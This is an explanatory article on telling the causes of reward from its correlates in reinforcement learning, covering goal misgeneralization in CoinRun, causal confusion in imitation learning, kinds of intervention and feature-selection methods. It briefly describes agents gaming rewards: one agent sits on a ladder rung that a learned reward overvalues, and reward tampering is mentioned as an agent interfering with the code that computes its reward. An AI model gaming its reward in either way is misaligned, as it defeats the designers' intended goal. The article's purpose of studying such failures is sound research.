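# Using interventions and exploration to tell the causes of reward from its correlates

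## Causes and correlates of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. Usually several things in the environment rise and fall with the reward, but only some of them cause it. An agent that has learned to pursue things that don't cause the reward can do well in training and then fail in a new environment. One way to identify the causes is to change things deliberately and see how the reward responds.

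The problem appears in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version where the coin is worth 10 and always sits against the right-hand wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level. The agent has only the pixels and the reward to learn from, and doesn't know, as a person would, that coins in games are for collecting. When the experimenters later moved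 the coin, their agents generally ran past it.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *state* is the whole game situation at one moment, including the positions of the character, the coin and the obstacles. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as a jump or a step to the right. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes this rule. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode, here 10 or 0. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state, such as the coin's position or whether the character is touching the coin.

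A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly causes the second. In CoinRun, the agent's actions move the character, so an arrow runs from the actions to the character's position. The character's position and the coin's position each have an arrow into "contact with the coin", and contact has an arrow into the reward. Contact is therefore the *direct cause*, or *parent*, of the reward, because changing it while holding every other feature fixed would change the reward. This change is hypothetical, since nobody can change contact in the game without moving something. The actions and the two positions are *ancestors* of the reward, because a chain of arrows leads from each of them to it. Whether a cause is direct depends on which features the graph includes. If the graph leaves out contact, the two positions become the parents, since the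 reward then depends directly on whether they coincide.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value, rather than just observing the value it has. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler, but if somebody breaks the barometer and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. With X for the reading and Y for the pressure, P(Y | X = 0) describes the pressure when the barometer happens to read zero, while P(Y | do(X = 0)) describes the pressure after somebody sets it to zero. The *do-operator* marks the intervention, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into X and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In the CoinRun training levels, the probability of a reward given that the character has reached the far right is 1. After do(coin position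 = middle of the level), it is 0, because touching the coin ends the level, so a character that reaches the far right must have missed the coin.

### Three kinds of correlate

A *correlate of reward* is a feature that varies with the reward in the data without being a direct cause of it. Such a correlation can arise in three ways, and it breaks down under different conditions in each case.

The feature may be an indirect cause of reward. In CoinRun, going right is an indirect cause because it takes the character to the coin. Langosco and colleagues built a clearer example, a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while keys by themselves earn nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys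 before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

An agent still needs to take upstream causes into account. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be next. Likewise, an agent in the maze needs to know what keys are for. It goes wrong when it keeps collecting them after they no longer lead to chests.

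Alternatively, the feature and the direct cause may share a common cause. When the coin is against the end wall, the character's position determines both whether it touches the coin and whether it is next to the wall, so being near the wall correlates with reward without causing it. In a medical example from Kaddour and colleagues, a doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to fairly healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the records will show better health after the cheap ones.

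A feature may also be an effect of the reward or of the action. The best-known example comes from imitation learning, where a program copies recorded human behavior, so the question is what causes the human's action instead of what causes a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but drives badly, because on the road the light stays off until the network itself brakes. The paper also cites another group's driving results, in which networks that saw the car's recent path as well as the current scene predicted held-out human driving better than networks that didn't see the path (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, lower being better) but averaged more collisions (6.5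 against 3.4). Both collision figures have a wide spread, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but better prediction with worse driving is what one would expect from a network relying on traces of past actions.

All three kinds of correlate are harmless as long as new situations follow the same distribution as the training data. An upstream cause stops predicting reward when its link to the direct cause changes, as it did when keys became plentiful. A feature that shares a cause with another feature stops predicting reward when something changes it without changing the other. An effect stops predicting reward when something other than its usual cause sets it.

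Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* which features keep a constant relation to the target across environments that differ through interventions on the features. They assume no hidden common causes and no intervention on the target itself, along with some technical conditions. The features with a constant relation are the target's direct causes, any of its effects that the interventions have not reached, and the other direct causes of those effects. Intervening on more of the effects shrinks this set until only the direct causes remain. An effect is therefore a good predictor until something interferes with it, and a predictor that uses one keeps working if later disturbances hit only features that earlier ones had already hit.

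A correlate of reward can stop predicting reward once an agent learns to pursue it, because the agent's own behavior changes the distribution of states it encounters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. The agent trained on a learned reward function that gave reward in states where real reward usually followed, including the top of the ladder. According to the paper, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, even though the game had not changed.

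### Why more of the same data does not help

Take two hypotheses about CoinRun: the game pays for touching the coin, or it pays for reaching the right-hand end. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(data | coin) / P(data | right end)

In a training level, both hypotheses predict a reward of 10 for a character that gets to the end and 0 for one that dies on the way. Every outcome has the same probability under both, so the *likelihood ratio* is 1. Each episode therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and somebody who began at 4 to 1 in favor of the right-hand end will still be at 4 to 1 after a hundred thousand episodes. Noise in the reward makes no difference, since both hypotheses predict the same noisy readings.

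Suppose we move the coin to the middle of one level, the character touches it, and the reward reading is right 90% of the time. A reading of 10 then has probability 0.9 if the coin causes the reward and 0.1 if the right-hand end does, a ratio of 9. The odds shift from 4 to 1 against the coin to 9 to 4 in its favor, or a probability of about 69%. A second result that agrees brings the ratio to 9 × 9 = 81 and the probability to about 95%. A second result that disagrees returns the odds to 4 to 1 against the coin. Multiplying the ratios assumes independent errors, so if the sensor fails the same way every time, the second reading adds no information.

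So one altered level can reveal more about what causes reward than any number of ordinary ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this difference between levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. "Go right" is a *proxy goal*: it calls for nearly the same behavior as the true goal in training but different behavior in some new situations. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and *distinguishing* otherwise. Non-distinguishing levels never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

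Statisticians face the same problem. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) look for causes by finding features that keep the same relation to a target when other parts of the system change. If nothing changes, every candidate can pass this test. They note that with purely observational data from a joint Gaussian distribution, any subset of the features can satisfy their condition.

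### When the correlation is imperfect

Suppose the correlation is imperfect, and one training level in a hundred has the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. Ten thousand episodes will then include about a hundred that can distinguish the coin from the right-hand end as the cause of reward. If each of these yields a reading that is right 90% of the time, about 90 readings will favor the coin and 10 the right-hand end. The likelihood ratio in favor of the coin is then roughly 9^80, or 10^76, which is enough to outweigh any sensible prior.

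The data also partly distinguish the kinds of correlate. In a causal graph, once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything else except its direct and indirect effects. Once contact with the coin is known, being near the wall or having gone right gives no further information about the reward. But an effect of the reward, such as a lamp that lights whenever a reward arrives, still improves the prediction if the reward is at all noisy, even when the model already includes every direct cause.

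But training a neural network is different from weighing hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and it can settle on the correlate even when the data favor the cause. This is partly because the levels that distinguish the two are rare and so have little effect on average return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the correlate everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to prove that training which stops within a small margin of the optimum can end with such a policy, but they leave open how likely that is.

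How easily a network can extract a feature also affects how much it relies on that feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial classification tasks with two features. One indicated the right answer 90% of the time. The other did so 85% of the time, but they amplified it 64-fold in the input. Networks relied on the amplified feature more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models.

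Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that covers the perfect and the imperfect case together. They treat a learner as choosing the model with the lowest total cost:

total cost = complexity of the model + N × excess prediction error per example

Both terms are in bits, and N is the number of training examples. Two models have equal totals when N is the difference in their complexity divided by the difference in their error per example. With more data than that, the learner prefers the more complex model. Suppose recognizing the coin takes 1,000 bits more than recognizing "right". If using the coin lowers the error by 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it after 10,000 examples. If it lowers the error by only 0.001 bits, the switch takes a million examples. If the correlation is perfect, the error is the same either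 way and the learner never switches. In tests on colored images of handwritten digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts. The formula also implies that with still more data, a learner may move from the causal features to complicated cues that predict slightly better in the training environments but fail elsewhere.

Those experiments concern classification, and it isn't obvious that the numbers apply to agents. In one direct test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze game, placing it at random within a region around the upper right corner. As they gradually enlarged the region, "go to the corner" became a worse guide to the cheese. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising.

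### Three things called reward

So far "reward" has meant the number that reaches the agent. The word has two other common uses, and an experiment that identifies the causes of reward in one sense may provide little evidence about its causes in the other senses.

The *reward signal* is what the program or sensor computes, such as 10 when the agent touches the coin in CoinRun. The *intended reward* is what the designer wanted the signal to measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues separate the two in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because an agent may be able to raise the signal without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the code that computes it. The two coincide in CoinRun, which is part of why the game is a convenient example.

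A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts which of two outcomes a person would prefer and then supplies the reward for training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as a proxy for a true reward that the agent never sees. The reward model can pick up correlates of the true reward before the agent has learned anything, a problem that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls reward confusion.

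For one task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated about 52,000 training comparisons from a known true reward so that they could check the result. The model ranked 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one in the mouth. A robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, their scores were −27 and 129, respectively.

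This failure is separate from the one in CoinRun, where the signal was right and the agent still learned the wrong goal, but both can happen in the same system. Moving the coin would quickly expose the CoinRun failure, and putting the spoon behind the head and asking a person what they think of it would quickly expose the other. Such tests are easy to propose when the suspect feature is already known. A real environment may have dozens of candidate features, and nobody wants a robot to enter some of the states that would separate them. The remaining questions are how many interventions it takes to find the direct causes of reward and what the agent puts at risk by making them.

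## What counts as an intervention on a feature

In the CoinRun training levels, the level generator sets the coin's position C based on the end wall's position W. Its rule is a conditional distribution P(C | W) that puts all the probability on the spot beside the wall. An intervention on the coin's position replaces this rule and leaves every other rule of the game unchanged.

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, formalize this by adding a switch to the causal graph. The switch has no causes inside the system, and its only arrow leads to the feature under study. While the switch is off, the system runs as usual. Turning it on replaces the rule that sets the feature's value, and different kinds of intervention use different replacement rules.

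### Setting, randomizing and shifting

An experimenter *sets* the coin's position by replacing P(C | W) with a fixed value, such as the middle of the level, and then records the reward that the character earns there. An experimenter *randomizes* it by having the generator draw the position from a distribution Q(C) that is independent of the wall, and then compares rewards across many levels. Randomizing guards against selection mistakes. Someone choosing levels by hand might move the coin only in the easy ones, which would make its position correlate with difficulty.

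Setting and randomizing are both *hard* interventions, because they cut the arrow from the wall to the coin. A *soft* intervention changes the rule but keeps the arrow, so the new distribution Q(C | W) still depends on the wall. One example is a *shift*, such as placing the coin three steps to the left of where the generator would have put it. In Eberhardt and Scheines's income example, assigning people incomes at random is a hard intervention. Adding $10,000 a year to what they already earn is a soft one, because their education and family background still affect the total. In biology, according to *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024), knocking out a gene is a hard intervention and silencing it is a soft one.

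Results from a soft intervention take more care to interpret. If the coin is always three steps from the wall, their positions still correlate perfectly, and any hidden common cause still operates. We learn something by comparing the shifted levels with ordinary ones, because the reward now arrives three steps before the wall, as it should if the coin causes it. Soft interventions can also be harder to carry out, since any interference with a system may accidentally remove some of the target's usual causes, as *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) points out.

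The change also has to be large enough to reveal any effect on reward. If the experimenter moves the coin by one pixel, a character heading for the wall will still touch it and collect the usual reward of 10. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) calls an intervention strong when it induces a change large enough, relative to the noise, for a statistical test to detect in a limited sample. An unchanged reward is evidence that a feature doesn't cause reward only if the intervention was strong in this sense.

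### Setting several features

An *atomic* intervention, which sets one feature, can show that the feature causes reward, but not that it does so directly. Suppose an experimenter gives the agent an extra key in one of the training mazes with keys and chests. The return goes up because the agent opens one more chest. If the experimenter also fixes the number of chests the agent opens, the extra key doesn't change the return. To test whether a feature is a direct cause, the experimenter therefore has to vary it while holding the others at chosen values.

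Atomic interventions can also miss a cause. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, discuss a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, each accurately enough to break it. The bottle survives only if both are stopped. Similarly, if a reward arrives when either of two lamps is lit, an experimenter who starts with both on and switches off only one in each trial will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. Under the paper's formal definition, one variable depends directly on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the other variables. The reward therefore depends directly on each lamp, because switching that lamp changes the reward when the other is off.

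When experimenters randomize several features together, they should draw the values independently. If a single random bit decides both where the coin goes and what color the wall is, the position and the color will still be perfectly correlated.

### What the experimenter reads afterward

In these examples the experimenter measures the reward, so the results are about what causes the reward signal. The same manipulations can answer other questions, such as what causes an expert's actions, if the experimenter changes a feature and watches what the expert does. With the dashboard light that comes on when a driver brakes, the experimenter would switch on the light and see whether the driver brakes. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, write the expected result as P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake). They suggest that imitation learning should aim to match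 what the expert would do if somebody put them into a given state, but leave the method for future research.

The third possible reading is a person's judgment of the outcome, for example when someone looks at a spoon behind a patient's head and says whether it's in a good place. This judgment is evidence about what the person wants, not about the reward signal.

### Choosing actions is not varying features separately

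An agent can change features only through its actions. In CoinRun it can walk right or jump, but no action moves the coin. In the training levels, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end therefore always occur together, even if the agent tries every action in every state it reaches. *Learning by Doing* (2024) treats an agent's policy as a way of assigning treatments to the state variables. To define these treatments properly, the paper has to assume that the action space has the same span as the state space, which in effect means an action for every variable. CoinRun is far from meeting this assumption. The paper also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

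A freely chosen action isn't necessarily an intervention, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then freely chooses to set a barometer's dial to match. The dial still predicts storms without causing them. An agent's policy similarly picks actions according to the state, so one might doubt whether the agent's own data can establish even what its actions cause.

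Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, prove that the data can do this under one main condition. The learning agent must be able to observe everything on which the policy that generated the data based its actions. If O stands for those observations, A for the action and R for the reward, then

P(R | O, do(A = a)) = P(R | O, A = a)

The right-hand side is a frequency in the data. The two sides could differ because do(A = a) removes the arrows into the action. When those arrows are present, observing an action can provide information about what prompted it, and whatever prompted it may also affect the reward other than through the action. If O already includes everything that prompted the action, observing the action adds no such information, so the two sides are equal.

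An agent that learns from its own exploration meets the condition, even if some of its moves are random, because it has the same inputs as the policy choosing those moves. A program that learns from recorded games of Go also meets it, since the whole board is visible to everyone. The condition can fail when a program learns from someone who saw more than the recording includes.

A hockey example from the 2024 version of Schulte and Poupart's paper shows how large an error this can cause. The player and the goalie are each healthy half the time. A player near the goal shoots only when healthy, and a shot goes in only if the player is healthy and the goalie is unwell. A coach sees half of another team's close shots go in and orders his own players to shoot whenever they get close, but they score only a quarter of the time. The shots he watched all came from healthy players, so each had a 1/2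 chance of going in. His own players also shoot when injured, which lowers the chance to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A player who knows their own health would not make this mistake.

The theorem concerns the effects of actions, so it doesn't solve the CoinRun problem. An agent in the training levels can correctly learn that going right causes reward. But "the coin causes reward" and "reaching the right-hand end causes reward" imply the same value of P(R | O, do(A = a)) for every action in every state of those levels, so learning all these probabilities perfectly wouldn't show which hypothesis is true. To decide between them, the agent would need P(R | do(C = c)), but it has no action that sets C. Schulte and Poupart restrict the theorem to interventions on actions, although they note that the do-operator makes sense for any variable in the graph, including the player's health. As possible future work,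 they describe an exploring agent that experiments to learn the causal structure of the state variables.

Some actions do separate features. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent can pick up a key and get no reward until it opens a chest, so it can learn from its own data that keys are not a direct cause of reward. But the training mazes never contain a spare key, so the agent cannot learn there what a spare key is worth. Whether an agent's behavior counts as an intervention on a feature therefore depends on the environment as well as on how much the agent explores. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats the choice of whether to intervene, and on which variables, as a separate learning task.

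### Hard cases

Moving the end wall and the coin together isn't an intervention on either feature, because it breaks the requirement that the switch has only one arrow. Eberhardt and Scheines mention such "fat-hand" interventions and warn that their own results don't hold for them in general. The experimenter can still treat the move as an intervention on the pair. If the reward changes, at least one of the two features matters, but the experimenter has to move them separately to find out which. Moving the coin alone may also change whether the character touches it, but this is still an intervention on the coin's position, because contact is a consequence of that position and its effect on reward is part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

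The second route is sometimes easy to overlook. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, patients who take a drug recover faster because being given a treatment helps them, while the drug itself does nothing. The experimenter controlled who took the drug, but giving it affected recovery by a route that didn't depend on the drug itself, so the experiment would make the drug appear effective.

Nobody can set the weather, but it still makes sense to ask what would happen to a self-driving car's reward under do(rain), just as the moon causes the tides although nobody can move it. An intervention also doesn't need a person to perform it. A rainstorm can serve as one if whatever caused it affects the reward only through the rain. The season usually fails this condition because it also affects traffic.

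A simulator also avoids the problem, because rain there is a setting the experimenter can change. But the result applies to real roads only if simulated rain works through the same causal processes as real rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection about laboratory models of earthquakes, which can leave out processes that become important at full scale. Adding rain to the camera image is a weaker substitute because the road stays dry. It can test whether the policy responds to the look of rain, but not whether rain affects the reward.

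Finally, an experimenter may change a feature without observing the reward. Someone who moves the coin and films the result has intervened on the coin's position and may learn how the character's path changes, but learns nothing about what causes reward. Some kinds of data augmentation are easy to confuse with a reward experiment. If a programmer recolors the coin in a recorded frame and keeps the old reward, the programmer is assuming that color doesn't affect reward. A network trained on many such examples may well learn to ignore color, even though nobody has tested that assumption.

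### Re-weighting recorded data

Changing how often a learner sees each recorded example is the borderline case. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 100 of 10,000 recorded levels. Giving each of those levels a weight of 99 makes them count for as much as the other 9,900, so the coin is away from the wall in half of the weighted data. If nothing unrecorded affected both the coin's position and the reward, the weighted data can approximate what a randomized experiment would have produced. But weighting doesn't change the rule that places the coin, so it is not an intervention by the definition above. The evidence about coins away from the wall still comes from only 100 levels, and if there had been no such levels, weighting could not have supplied that evidence.

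Re-weighting can still help with the training problem described earlier, in which a network settles on a correlate even though the data favor the cause. But the informative examples are hard to find without knowing which correlate to look for. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to find them in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment.

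Their first method trains several networks, called an ensemble, to estimate Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s. From each network they compute the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is an average of the network's estimates for all the actions in that state, with more weight on the better ones. Subtracting it removes any constant difference between the networks' estimates, which doesn't affect which action is best. Each example's score is the variance of the advantage across the ensemble, and examples with higher scores come up more often in training. One version scores the recorded action, and another scores the action the network currently prefers. The second method uses the *temporal-difference error*, which is the gap between Q(s, a) and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

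They compared these methods with uniform sampling on three tasks:

- In Traffic-World, a car has to cross a grid with a traffic light. A yellow tile flashes whenever the vehicle in front has stopped, and obeying the tile instead of the light is optimal for 98% of the data points. With uniform sampling, the agent needed four times as many training steps as one trained on images without the tile. Agents trained with the tile and active sampling did about as well as the one that never saw it, although the temporal-difference method varied a lot between runs.
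- In a maze, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and at a random place in 200. (The appendix gives these counts the other way round.) Active sampling matched the best performance of uniform sampling in half the training steps, and both ended up with similar rewards.
- In the Atari racing game Enduro, the images displayed the agent's previous action. Active sampling learned faster here too, and its highest reward was about 40% above that of uniform sampling. It did better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it.

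The scores picked out the right examples in at least one check. In Traffic-World, cases where the tile flashed but the recorded car moved forward anyway were in the 98th percentile for variance. Better uncertainty estimates also helped. In Enduro, a group of three networks learned faster when a group of ten chose its examples.

The maze result fits the view that active sampling mainly speeds up learning from evidence already in the data, since uniform sampling eventually did as well. The Enduro result is more encouraging but may not be typical. When the experimenters added the previous action to 20 Atari games, only a few showed this kind of confusion. They also left noisy rewards for future work. An unpredictable reward produces a large temporal-difference error however long training continues, so the method could concentrate on noise.

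Later theory helps explain the speed-up and its limits. In the compression formula of Marty and colleagues, raising the share of informative examples from 1% to 50% makes the average saving in prediction error about 50 times larger, so a learner should switch to the more complex model after about a fiftieth as many examples. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes new examples and re-weighting repeats old ones. Schulte and Poupart's analysis implies that re-weighting is also limited when the recording omits something that influenced the actions. The coach's footage contains no shots by injured players, so re-weighting the shots he saw could not have corrected his estimate from 1/2 to 1/4.

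An ensemble may also disagree about states missing from the dataset, such as a level with the coin in the middle when every recorded coin is beside the wall. This disagreement helps in choosing which experiment to run, but someone still has to create the state and observe what happens.

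## Testing candidate causes by expert queries and trial runs

De Haan and colleagues test which features cause an expert's actions in one of two ways. They either ask the expert what to do in states where candidate policies disagree, or run candidate policies in the environment and record the scores they get. They believe theirs was the first work to address causal structure in imitation learning directly.

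In the brake-light example from "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning", a second network learns from the same recordings with the dashboard masked out. It has less information but drives better, because it has to base its braking on pedestrians instead of the light.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces the problem from the car example in five standard tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task adds the expert's previous action to the learner's input, either as an extra number in the state or as a small digit on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action is a good guess at the next one. Learners with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without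 it or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but played worse.

Statistical tests on the recordings don't solve the problem. A standard test checks whether a feature still provides information about the expert's action once we know the previous state and action. In MountainCar the true causes, position and velocity, carry 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the next action, and the previous action carries 0.654. Given the previous state and action, the figures fall to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so by this test none of the three would count as a cause. The previous state and action determine the car's position and velocity exactly, so knowing these as well adds no information.

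### One network for every subset

With n features, there are 2^n possible answers to the question of which ones influence the expert. MountainCar has three features (position, velocity and previous action) and therefore 8 subsets. Training a separate policy for each would be easy there, but 30 features would require more than a billion policies. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act as any of them:

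π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of features and G is a list of n ones and zeros that says which features the policy may use. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which replaces every hidden feature with zero. The network f also receives G itself, so that it can tell a velocity of zero from a hidden velocity. Training minimizes

average over G and the recordings of ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A)

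where A is the expert's action and ℓ measures the error in predicting it (squared error for continuous actions, cross-entropy for discrete ones). In practice, each training example comes with a new G, drawn by flipping a fair coin for each feature.

After training, setting G = (1, 1, 0) in MountainCar gives a policy that uses only position and velocity, while G = (1, 1, 1) gives one that uses all three inputs. Choosing between them requires new evidence beyond the recordings, because extra information rarely makes predictions of recorded actions worse.

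### Asking the expert

A person could answer many kinds of question, such as which of two outcomes is better or whether to take over from a struggling agent. The expert here only says which action to take in a given state. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the mixture of policies, drawing a random subset G for each episode, and record the states it reaches.
2. Give each state a disagreement score, D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a subset's policy gives the same action probabilities as the mixture and grows as they diverge.
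3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Draw subsets repeatedly and measure how well each one's policy predicts the expert's answers. Fit a weight for each feature to these results by linear regression, and draw later subsets with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w · G is the sum of the weights of the included features.
5. Return the most probable subset.

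Suppose the car has just started to roll back after climbing part of the right-hand slope, and its previous action was to push right. A policy that relies on the previous action pushes right again with probability 0.9. One that relies on velocity pushes left with probability 0.9, to gain speed for the next climb. An equal mixture of the two gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the disagreement score is about 0.53 bits. If the expert answers "left", that is evidence for velocity and against the previous action. If both policies pushed left with probability 0.9, the score would be 0, and the expert's answer would not help distinguish them.

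This procedure is looser than a textbook intervention because it doesn't set the features one at a time. But it does change the source of the previous action, which was always the expert in the recordings and is the sampled policy in the new states. The expert therefore has to respond to previous actions that an expert would not have taken.

### Running the candidates

When there is no expert to ask, or the states in question are too dangerous to put one in, the other version of the method uses the return instead. It draws a subset G, runs the policy for that subset for one episode, records the return, refits the weights to all the results so far, and repeats. This version doesn't require identifying which step earned the reward.

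The following invented returns show how the weights work. MountainCar subtracts one point per time step, so a return closer to zero means a faster escape, and an episode in which the car never escapes scores −200.

| Features the policy can use | Return |
|---|---|
| None | −200 |
| Position | −200 |
| Velocity | −150 |
| Previous action | −200 |
| Position, velocity | −130 |
| Position, previous action | −200 |
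| Velocity, previous action | −180 |
| All three | −170 |

If each subset runs once, a feature's weight is the average return of the four subsets that include it minus the average return of the four that don't. For velocity, this is −157.5 − (−200) = 42.5. The weight is 7.5 for position and −17.5 for the previous action. The method keeps velocity and position because their weights are positive.

With only eight subsets, one could pick the best run. The weights become useful when there are more features, because 30 features have over a billion subsets but only 30 weights, and every episode provides some evidence about each weight. The weights also determine which subset to try next. Feature i appears in a new trial with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w_i / τ)), where the temperature τ controls how readily the algorithm keeps trying subsets that look worse.

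### Results

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes brought the learner close to the performance of one that never saw the previous action, and de Haan and colleagues confirmed that the method had picked the right features. On Hopper they also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Its training curves were about the same with and without the previous action, so that feature didn't mislead it. This makes sense because GAIL evaluates the learner on its own behavior in the environment, but it has to collect a lot of that behavior.

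DAgger is the natural comparison for expert queries. It runs the current learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The new method's plots in the preprint by de Haan and colleagues stop at fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and about 140 on Hopper. The difference is plausible because DAgger has to learn a policy from the answers, while the new method only has to choose among policies it has already trained. However, the queries closed only part of the gap on these tasks, and GAIL with 1,500 episodes did better on Hopper. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the counts don't show how well the method would work with human experts, who may be slow or inconsistent.

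Atari games come as pixels, so de Haan and colleagues first trained another network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The preprint gives these scores for the best models after 1,000 trial episodes:

| Learner | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Compressed images | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Compressed images showing the previous action | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
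| The same, after trial runs | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

Trial runs recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half of it in Enduro. In UpNDown, the score was higher than with compressed images without the digit but lower than with the original images. To check what the method had learned in Pong, the researchers replaced the numbers it had rejected with random values and decoded the images again. The digit showing the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

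Expert queries didn't work on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A Pong policy, for instance, could agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball in the few frames that decide the point.

### What the method assumes

The features have to be disentangled, meaning that each number in the state should stand for one property that can vary separately. Suppose the learner receives p = (v + a)/√2 and q = (v − a)/√2 instead of the velocity v and the previous action a. Keeping either number brings in some of the previous action, and dropping both loses the velocity, so no subset is right. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the three MountainCar features. After 30 trial episodes, the return was −137 with the original features and −145 with the rotated ones. After 20 expert queries,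 it was −140 with the original features and −165 with the rotated ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the one for trial runs is small, and they give no error bars. The requirement is a serious one for camera images, because an autoencoder has to happen to separate the causes from the correlates before anyone knows which is which.

**The score has to be roughly additive.** A single weight can't represent a feature that helps alongside some features and hurts alongside others. Suppose that repeating the previous action helps a policy that can't see velocity, because it keeps the car moving in one direction for a while, but hurts a policy that can. Let the returns be −200 with neither feature, −160 with the previous action alone, −130 with velocity alone and −160 with both. If all four subsets run equally often, velocity gets a weight of +35 and the previous action gets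 +5. Both weights are positive, so the method keeps both features and scores −160, although velocity alone would score −130.

Later trials may correct this mistake, because the algorithm chooses subsets that include velocity more and more often. If nine trials in ten include velocity, the average effect of the previous action is 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 40 = −23, and the previous action's weight turns negative. But the algorithm must keep trying subsets without the previous action, which it will rarely do if the temperature is low.

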